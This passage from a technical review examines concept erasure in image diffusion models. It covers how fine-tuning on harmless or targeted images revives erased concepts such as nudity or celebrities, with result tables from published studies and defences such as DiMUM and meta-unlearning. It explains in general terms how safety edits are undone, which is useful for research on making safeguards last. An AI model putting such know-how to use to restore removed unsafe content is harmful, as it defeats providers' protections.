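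Supplying a nude picture with no caption, or with one that makes no sensitive neuron fire, would therefore give the same result as without erasure. Consistent with this, Rusanovsky and colleagues found that AdvUnlearn, which they class among the methods that change text vectors, regenerated nude pictures at 34.22 decibels, against 34.21 for the unedited model. But the methods that change the denoiser did no better at preventing this, so the result is not evidence that text edits are especially weak.

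The outcome is harder to predict when the caption does trigger the edit. Of the methods Lu and colleagues tested with partly finished images, UCE, RECE and ESD-x are the most similar to OrthoEraser, because they change only how the denoiser takes in text. After the shorter start, the target returned in 37% to 43% of the images from these three methods. A similar result seems likely for OrthoEraser. Removing the target from the text vectors stops guidance from pushing the picture towards nudity, but it does not necessarily push the picture away, and the denoiser can continue what is already in the image. At an edit strength of 3, the subtraction might overshoot enough to steer away from the target, but only an experiment could show this.

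OrthoEraser changes a given prompt's text vectors in the same way every time, so any part of the concept it leaves in them is present whatever the starting noise.

No published experiment appears to test OrthoEraser with prompts designed to defeat it, with many starting noises per prompt, or with a supplied image. How much this matters depends on what users can send. A service that accepts only text and runs the edit on its own computers needs the edit to keep the concept out whatever prompt a user writes. If the service also lets users upload pictures for editing, it needs a safeguard that acts on images, such as a check of the finished picture, even if the edit works well on text prompts.

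## Whether further training or access to the weights brings the concept back

People who download an image model often fine-tune it on their own pictures, for example to teach it a product or a drawing style. This can bring back a concept that the developer erased, even when none of the new pictures shows it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) named this effect "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning*. Unlike searching for a prompt or starting noise that recovers the concept, fine-tuning changes the model, and the person doing it may not intend to bring the concept back.

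### Why harmless training can undo an edit

Komaei Koma and colleagues point out that erasure by training allows only a limited number of updates, because more would damage the rest of the model. The edited weights therefore stay close to the originals, and most of what the model used to draw the concept survives. *An Illusion of Unlearning* finds a similar problem in classifiers, where many unlearning methods appear to succeed mainly because the last layer no longer matches the features it receives.

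A simple approximation shows how training can undo such an edit. Let δ be the difference between the edited and the original weights, and suppose that the original weights were about the best possible for the harmless images. The edit then raises the training loss on those images by roughly ½δᵀHδ, where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A training step of size η changes the edit to

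δ′ = (I − ηH)δ

Fine-tuning shrinks the parts of the edit that harm ordinary images and leaves the parts that do not affect them. If a harmful part loses 0.5% of its length per step, less than 1% of it is left after 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning therefore repairs the collateral damage, but it also undoes the erasure where the same weight changes caused both.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give a related explanation for the concept's return in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*. Erasure by training usually stops before the weights have settled. Some methods train the model to increase its error on the target, a process with no natural end point. Others train it to process a picture of the target as if the caption described something else, which makes little sense when the picture is nearly finished. Ordinary training then moves the unsettled weights back towards the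 original model.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude from a proof for a simplified, linear denoiser that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the fine-tuning data overlap with the erased directions. But the proof concerns the weights, which can become active again without bringing the concept back. If the fine-tuning images contain nothing along an erased direction, the best linear denoiser removes everything along it as noise, so the finished picture would not show the concept.

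### What came back after fine-tuning

Suriyakumar and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned each edited model. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained for 1,000 steps on 250 generated images of ten other celebrities. SDD, one of the methods, trains the model to treat the target's prompt like an empty one. SalUn and SHS first select the weights most closely tied to the target and train those. MACE combines a formula with training. The figures are the shares of images in which a classifier still recognised the erased people or objects (cars, ships and birds):

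| Method | Kind of edit | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Trained | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | Trained | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| EraseDiff | Trained | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | Trained | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | Trained | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | Formula and training | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
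| UCE | Formula | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Some of these cases, such as SalUn's on objects, are failed erasures rather than revivals, but the contrast between ESD and UCE is still very large. When Suriyakumar and colleagues erased only five or ten celebrities with UCE, recognition after fine-tuning still averaged no more than 0.4%. This smaller test matters because other teams found that erasing 100 celebrities with UCE can ruin the model, and a ruined model cannot draw the erased people either. With only five or ten erased, the model can still draw most other people. UCE's test was also harder, because Suriyakumar and colleagues retrained all of its model's weights and gave most of the other models only a small trainable addition.

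UCE did less well on unsafe content. Q16 still flagged 64.9% of images before fine-tuning, so UCE had erased little that fine-tuning could bring back, and the rate rose only to 67.0%. ESD's rate on the same prompts rose from 54.7% to 84.0%.

Fine-tuning sometimes brought a concept back under the wrong prompt, so that a request for an airplane produced a car. For every method, this happened with fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts.

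George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, trained edited versions of the same model on ten concepts in sequence. According to the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning*, they used 50 generated images per concept. For "golf ball", the concepts ranged from golf clubs to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They kept the target's name out of the prompts and used a classifier to remove images that showed it. A classifier then looked for the target in about 100 new images:

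| Method | Golf ball, before | Golf ball, after | Van Gogh's style, before | Van Gogh's style, after | Nudity, before | Nudity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 54% | 8% | 44% | 24% | 73% |
| SalUn | 0% | 46% | 15% | 70% | – | – |
| MACE | 0% | 15% | – | – | 16% | 70% |
| RECELER | 0% | 4% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 61% |
| UCE | 1% | 11% | 31% | 53% | – | – |

The unedited model scored between 95% and 98% on all three targets. George and colleagues' claim that erased concepts "will revive" after fine-tuning is too general, since UCE's rate was only 5% for dogs and 2% for Pikachu at the end of the sequence. But the rate rose from 4% to 24% for Brad Pitt, whom the classifier recognised in 68% of the unedited model's images. An edit calculated with a formula is therefore not necessarily permanent.

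Their definition of revival can also miss a failed erasure, because it counts a concept as revived only if both the classifier's rate and the CLIP score pass a threshold. The supplement apparently lists nudity as not revived for MACE and RECELER because their CLIP scores stayed low, although the classifier found nudity in 70% and 61% of the images.

### Which conditions made revival more likely

The kind of edit mattered most, but the number of erased concepts, the amount of training and the choice of images also had some effect. Erasing more concepts made revival worse for ESD but had no clear effect on the other six methods that Suriyakumar and colleagues tested. After MACE was used to erase ten celebrities, 20 training steps were enough to bring some of them back.

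It is hard to separate the effect of the fine-tuning images' similarity to the target from the effect of the amount of training. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe their images as unrelated, but after erasing celebrities they trained on other celebrities. In George and colleagues' sequence, each later concept both adds training and changes the distance from the target. To separate the two, they also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the edited model on each concept alone. They counted the passes through the images, up to a limit of 91, until the CLIP score came within 0.02 of the original model's. They conclude that even general or unrelated prompts can revive an erased concept.

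Similarity between the training prompts and the erased concept probably matters. A training step on a text vector x changes a cross-attention matrix by a multiple of gxᵀ, where g depends on the error in the image. The output for the target's text vector c then changes by the same multiple of g(x·c). Training on "a portrait of" one celebrity therefore affects prompts for another, because their text vectors overlap, but it does not necessarily restore the output from before the erasure.

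Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence on how the choice of data affects revival, using a small model that generates images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. After SalUn had erased "automobile" in 20,000 steps, further training on the images used to preserve the other classes revived it in up to 37% of outputs, compared with up to 14% for different images of those classes. Both figures were higher, at 75% and 45%, when SalUn had trained for only 10,000 steps.

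No experiment varied only the size of the model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, recognition of erased celebrities rose from 29.1% to 92.9% for ESD and from 0.2% to 0.4% for UCE, similar to the results on version 1.4.

The effect also occurs outside image generation. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model unlearned a Harry Potter passage and was then trained on generic character descriptions.

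### How long each kind of edit lasts

Methods that edit activations, such as OrthoEraser, leave the weights unchanged, so they offer almost no protection once the provider publishes the weights. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about filters. This is not a weakness on a hosted service, where users can neither switch off the edit nor retrain the model.

Unlike the other activation edits, SNCE could perhaps be saved in the model file. If it subtracts the same vector at every token position, a developer could instead subtract that vector once from the constant term of the preceding layer. This would not work for OrthoEraser, because the amount it subtracts depends on the prompt.

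A provider can also weaken an activation edit by updating its own model. If it trains only the denoiser, OrthoEraser still produces the same altered text vectors, but the denoiser could learn to draw the target from them. If it trains the text encoder, the activations on which Shi and colleagues fitted their autoencoder change, so the provider would have to check the neurons again and perhaps retrain the autoencoder.

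A closed-form edit is copied along with the model, and in these tests it survived harmless fine-tuning better than a trained change did. The approximation above suggests that this is because UCE's formula keeps the outputs for retained concepts nearly constant, which leaves ordinary training less damage to repair. By that reasoning, SPEED and Double Projections should last at least as long, because their changes don't affect the listed concepts, but neither Suriyakumar and colleagues nor George and colleagues tested them.

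An erasure that survives harmless training may still fail against someone who wants the concept back. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, report that malicious fine-tuning can make a model relearn erased concepts, even when they were erased with methods designed to resist attacks, such as RECE. Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Concealment*, also found existing methods vulnerable in an analysis with full access to the models. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Roots Beneath the Cut*, warn that concepts can also return after pruning, which removes them by setting weights to zero.

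If the original weights are already public, as they are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a determined user can download them. Erasure then protects only the people who use the edited copy. Erasure can be more effective for a new model if the developer never releases the unedited version.

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that comparing an edited model with its public original can also reveal which concepts the developer erased and roughly how many. The results cover several erasure methods and both image and video models. This hardly matters for a cartoon character, but a provider that erases private individuals at their request could expose who asked. An activation edit on a hosted service avoids this risk because the provider publishes no edited weights.

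### Defences meant to last

DiMUM, a method by Yuan and colleagues, aims to bring the edited model to a stable end point. It pairs the target's prompts with images of something else and trains on these pairs, along with images of the concepts to be kept, using the ordinary denoising loss. For example, a prompt for Van Gogh's style comes to produce pictures in the Abstractionism style. If the training converges, the model already does well on both the substitute images and the kept concepts, so further training on harmless images should do little to bring the target back.

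The main test used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas. After erasing Van Gogh's style, Yuan and colleagues trained each edited model for up to 10,000 steps on generated images in other styles. The table gives the highest share of images in which a classifier again ranked Van Gogh among its top three styles, and the FID between the edited model's images and the retained ones before this further training:

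| Method | Van Gogh revived, 1,000 erasure steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | FID, 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 100% | 100% | 99% | 52.39 | 56.82 | 70.45 |
| ESD | 100% | 98% | 91% | 69.32 | 67.38 | 70.84 |
| SalUn | 78% | 39% | 9% | 43.08 | 41.05 | 41.00 |
| DiMUM | 17% | 2% | 1% | 42.71 | 40.93 | 48.07 |

At 2,000 steps, DiMUM had both the lowest revival rate and the best FID. Training for 5,000 steps reduced revival by another percentage point but worsened the FID by about seven points. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that had not yet converged. They do not report the unedited model's FID, so the total loss of image quality is unknown. The extra computation is modest but not negligible, since fine-tuning the base model on UnlearnCanvas took 20,000 steps.

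These results do not show that the erasure is irreversible. On the small CIFAR-10 model, the classes DiMUM erased still came back in 3% to 25% of images after 20,000 erasure steps and further training on the retained images. Doubling the erasure steps brought the three worst classes below 6%. The further training never included the erased concept, so these experiments do not show what happens when someone trains the model on Van Gogh's paintings. Yuan and colleagues left UCE out of the comparison because they group it with the filters and were testing fine-tuned models.

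Gao and colleagues address deliberate retraining. They argue that related harmless concepts make relearning easier, as "skin" does for "nudity". Their method, meta-unlearning, simulates a user's fine-tuning on the target during erasure and adjusts the weights so that this training goes badly. Let g_F be the gradient of the loss on images of the target and g_R the gradient on harmless images. The method makes g_F short, which slows relearning, and tries to make g_F·g_R negative. A small step of size τ that improves the target then changes the loss on harmless images by

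−τ g_F·g_R

which is positive, so the model gets worse at the related concepts that relearning depends on. Because the dot product is symmetric, a small step on the harmless images would also make the model worse at the target. The same condition should therefore help against accidental resurgence, at least for small steps and for images like those used in the simulation.

Gao and colleagues added this objective to ESD, SDD, UCE and RECE, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. They tested it against fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless images, including 100 steps on the erased characters SpongeBob and Snoopy. With this design, a legitimate user who trains the model on medical or beach photographs may produce gradients similar to those for nudity and damage harmless concepts without knowing why. *GIFT* (2025) also aims to protect models against malicious fine-tuning while retaining safe concepts.
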